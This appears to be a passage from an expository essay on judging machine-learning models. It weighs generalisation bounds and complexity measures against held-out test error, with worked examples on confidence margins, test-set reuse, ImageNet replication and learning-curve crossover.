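Sharpness measures how easily small changes to the weights spoil the fit to the training data. Its correlation of 0.48 means it orders about 74 per cent of pairs of networks correctly. The stretching bound orders only about 23 per cent correctly, so choosing the network with the larger bound would work better than choosing the one with the smaller bound. Correcting the constants in a bound cannot fix a reversed ranking. Among networks that differed only in depth, for example, VC dimension had a correlation of −0.91, because deeper networks have a larger VC dimension but had smaller generalisation gaps here.

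A high correlation can also be misleading. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a measure that tracked only a network's depth, and was otherwise random, would score 0.36. They therefore also compared networks that differed in a single setting and averaged the results. On this test, the best sharpness measure scored 0.52 and the depth-only measure scored 0.11.

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) objects that averages hide failures. It reports 1.6 million comparisons with 24 measures on two image datasets. Each compared two groups of networks that differed in one setting, such as four layers against five, with ten random starts each. Every measure got the order wrong every time for at least one pair of settings. One PAC-Bayes measure did well when the depth increased from three layers to four, but failed completely from four to five. Most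 measures predicted the effect of a larger training set, though some norm-based bounds occasionally increased with more data.

This standard judges measures by their worst case, so it is open to the same objection as worst-case bounds, because a measure can fail on one unusual pair of settings. Some measures were reliable for a large majority of pairs. The number of wrong rankings is also a poor guide to how much they raise test error. When Dziugaite and colleagues changed only the width, just 328 of 4,000 pairs of settings differed in test error by more than the measurement noise, so picking the wrong width would hardly have mattered in the other pairs.

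Bazinet and colleagues (2026) still describe norm-based bounds as generally vacuous and sometimes negatively correlated with generalisation. The disagreement rate that they estimate without labels can also help to compare models. If two models disagree on 0.5 per cent of inputs, choosing the worse one raises the error rate by at most half a percentage point.

### Testing on held-out data

The usual alternative is to set aside some labelled examples and test each model on them. *The State of Tight Bounds* describes bounds from such test data as the best available for judging how well a model will work. They hold for any data distribution and however rich the model class is.

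Suppose a model misclassifies 4% of 2,000 test examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, its risk is within 3.0 percentage points of 4%, with 95% confidence. Using the binomial distribution of the number of mistakes narrows the margin to about 0.9 points, because the measured error rate fluctuates less when errors are rare. Both margins hold whatever distribution the data come from.

Comparing two models on the same examples can be more accurate still. Suppose one makes 80 mistakes and the other 100. If their mistakes were independent, the difference of 20 would be about 1.5 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. If they share 70 mistakes, only the first model is wrong on 10 examples and only the second is wrong on 30, so the same difference is about 3.2 standard deviations.

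Held-out examples can't be used for training. Kearns and colleagues prove that, with high probability, choosing the model with the lowest held-out error does at most slightly worse than any other reasonable selection method would do with only the remaining training examples. The additional error is of order √(ln n/m), where m is the number of held-out examples. This guarantee is weak only if the learning curve drops sharply between the reduced training size and the full one. For the perceptrons with 1,000 weights of +1 or −1, the theoretical drop to zero error comes at about 1,249 examples. Holding out a tenth of 1,300 examples leaves 1,170, which is too few to reach that drop.

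Engineers often retrain the selected model on all the data, but the test result applies only to the version trained on part of it. Bottou gives the example of a polynomial classifier whose degree grows with the number of training examples. It might do well when trained on half the data but overfit when trained on all of it.

### Many models and one test set

The margins above apply to a model chosen before the test. If 100 models each have a true error of 4 per cent and make independent mistakes, the lowest test error among them will be about 2.9 per cent on 2,000 examples. Picking that model does no harm, because the models are equally good, but its reported error is too low.

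The union bound corrects for choosing among many models on the same test set. Covering 100 models at once widens Hoeffding's margin from 3.0 to 4.6 points, and the binomial margin from about 0.9 to 1.5. Testing only the chosen model on a fresh set of examples restores the original margin.

Reusing a test set is harder to handle, because researchers design new models after seeing how earlier ones scored. The union bound must then cover every model they might have built if the scores had been different. If they learn one yes-or-no fact from the test set in each of 1,000 rounds, there are about 2^1000 possible sequences of answers. With 50,000 test images, Hoeffding's margin grows from 0.6 percentage points for one model to about 8 points.

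In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. They collected new test images for ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new images, but their order hardly changed. A model that beat another on the old images tended to beat it by slightly more on the new ones. If years of reusing the old test images had caused the drop in accuracy, the later gains should have shrunk or disappeared on the new images. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute most of the drop to the new images being slightly harder. The worst case for reuse was again much too pessimistic, at least for ranking these models.

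### When the choice of method matters

Held-out estimates become unreliable with very little data. If we hold out 20 of 60 labelled examples, a measured error of 20 per cent has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Cross-validation uses the data more efficiently. It splits them into several parts, tests on each part after training on the others, and averages the results. But the rounds share training examples, so their results aren't independent. Kearns and colleagues could not extend their guarantees to this method.

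Anguita, Ghio and colleagues argue that data-dependent bounds can help to choose a classifier in such cases, even when they aren't tight. For example, when Madras and colleagues tested two hate-speech instructions, the bound correctly favoured the shorter one, even though the bound was about 36 points above the test error. This is only one comparison, and a bound that doesn't rise and fall with the test error could just as easily lead to the wrong choice.

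Planning how much data to collect differs from choosing a model, because the data don't exist yet and there is no comparison between models in which the slack could cancel. If a bound falls like 1/√n and is ten times too large, it overestimates the number of examples needed by a factor of a hundred. For a linear classifier with a VC dimension of 100 and a target of 2 percentage points for the expected gap, the formula from Sutherland's notes gives about 6 million examples. With the biased coins, about 7,200 examples reduce the expected excess risk to 2 points. An engineer with real data would do better to train on samples of several sizes and extrapolate the learning curve cautiously, since curves that fit those samples equally well can diverge at larger sizes.

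The size of the test set is easier to plan. If we expect an error of about 4 per cent and want a margin of one percentage point, we need about 1,500 examples by the binomial calculation and about 18,400 by Hoeffding's inequality.

When learning curves cross, the choice of model depends on the sample size. In another invented example, a simple model has a risk of 10 per cent plus 10/n, and a complex model has 4 per cent plus 100/n. The bounds overstate the 10/n and 100/n terms tenfold.

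| Examples | Risk, simple | Risk, complex | Bound, simple | Bound, complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11% | 14% | 20% | 104% |
| 10,000 | 10.1% | 5% | 11% | 14% |
| 100,000 | 10.01% | 4.1% | 10.1% | 5% |

The true curves cross at 1,500 examples but the bounds cross at 15,000, so anyone who relies on the bounds will choose the worse model at every sample size in between. If the terms shrank in proportion to 1/√n instead, the same tenfold slack would make the bounds cross at 100 times as many examples as the true curves.

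Held-out data can mislead here too. A test after training on 1,000 examples correctly shows that the simple model is more accurate at that size, but not that the complex one will be more accurate at 10,000. Training both on 250, 500 and 1,000 examples would suggest this, because the complex model's error falls from 44 to 24 to 14 per cent while the simple model's falls only from 14 to 12 to 11.

### When a worst-case guarantee is worth its price

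A worst-case learning guarantee is useful to someone who must promise a result before seeing any data. For example, a company might promise that its software will learn any customer's task to a stated accuracy from a stated number of examples. That promise has to cover the worst data source, because a hostile customer who knows the software could choose one that suits it badly. Once the customer has supplied independent examples from that source, a held-out test gives a much tighter bound on the learned model's risk.

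A certificate that doesn't depend on assumptions about the distribution is also valuable when one person builds a model and another relies on it. In the comments on *The State of Tight Bounds*, the post's author imagines a manager who has delegated a learning problem to an employee. The employee might report that the model gives the observed data a high probability, but so would a model that had memorised the data. An error bound gives the manager a check that rarely fails, even if the manager doesn't trust the employee's assumptions. If the manager has held back some labelled examples, the check can be both distribution-free and tight.

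All these guarantees, including those from held-out data, require independent examples from the distribution on which the model will be used. A commenter on the same post describes a prostate cancer detector tested only on men in the United States. The test results may not apply to patients elsewhere. Several samples from one patient also aren't independent. If 2,000 test scans come from 200 patients, and the model is either right on all ten of a patient's scans or wrong on all ten, the margin at 4 per cent error is about 2.7 points, compared with 0.9 if the scans were independent. A change in the data source can have a much larger effect. Recht and colleagues tried to reproduce the original ImageNet distribution when they collected new test images, but accuracy on the new images fell by about twenty times Hoeffding's margin for one model on the original test set.
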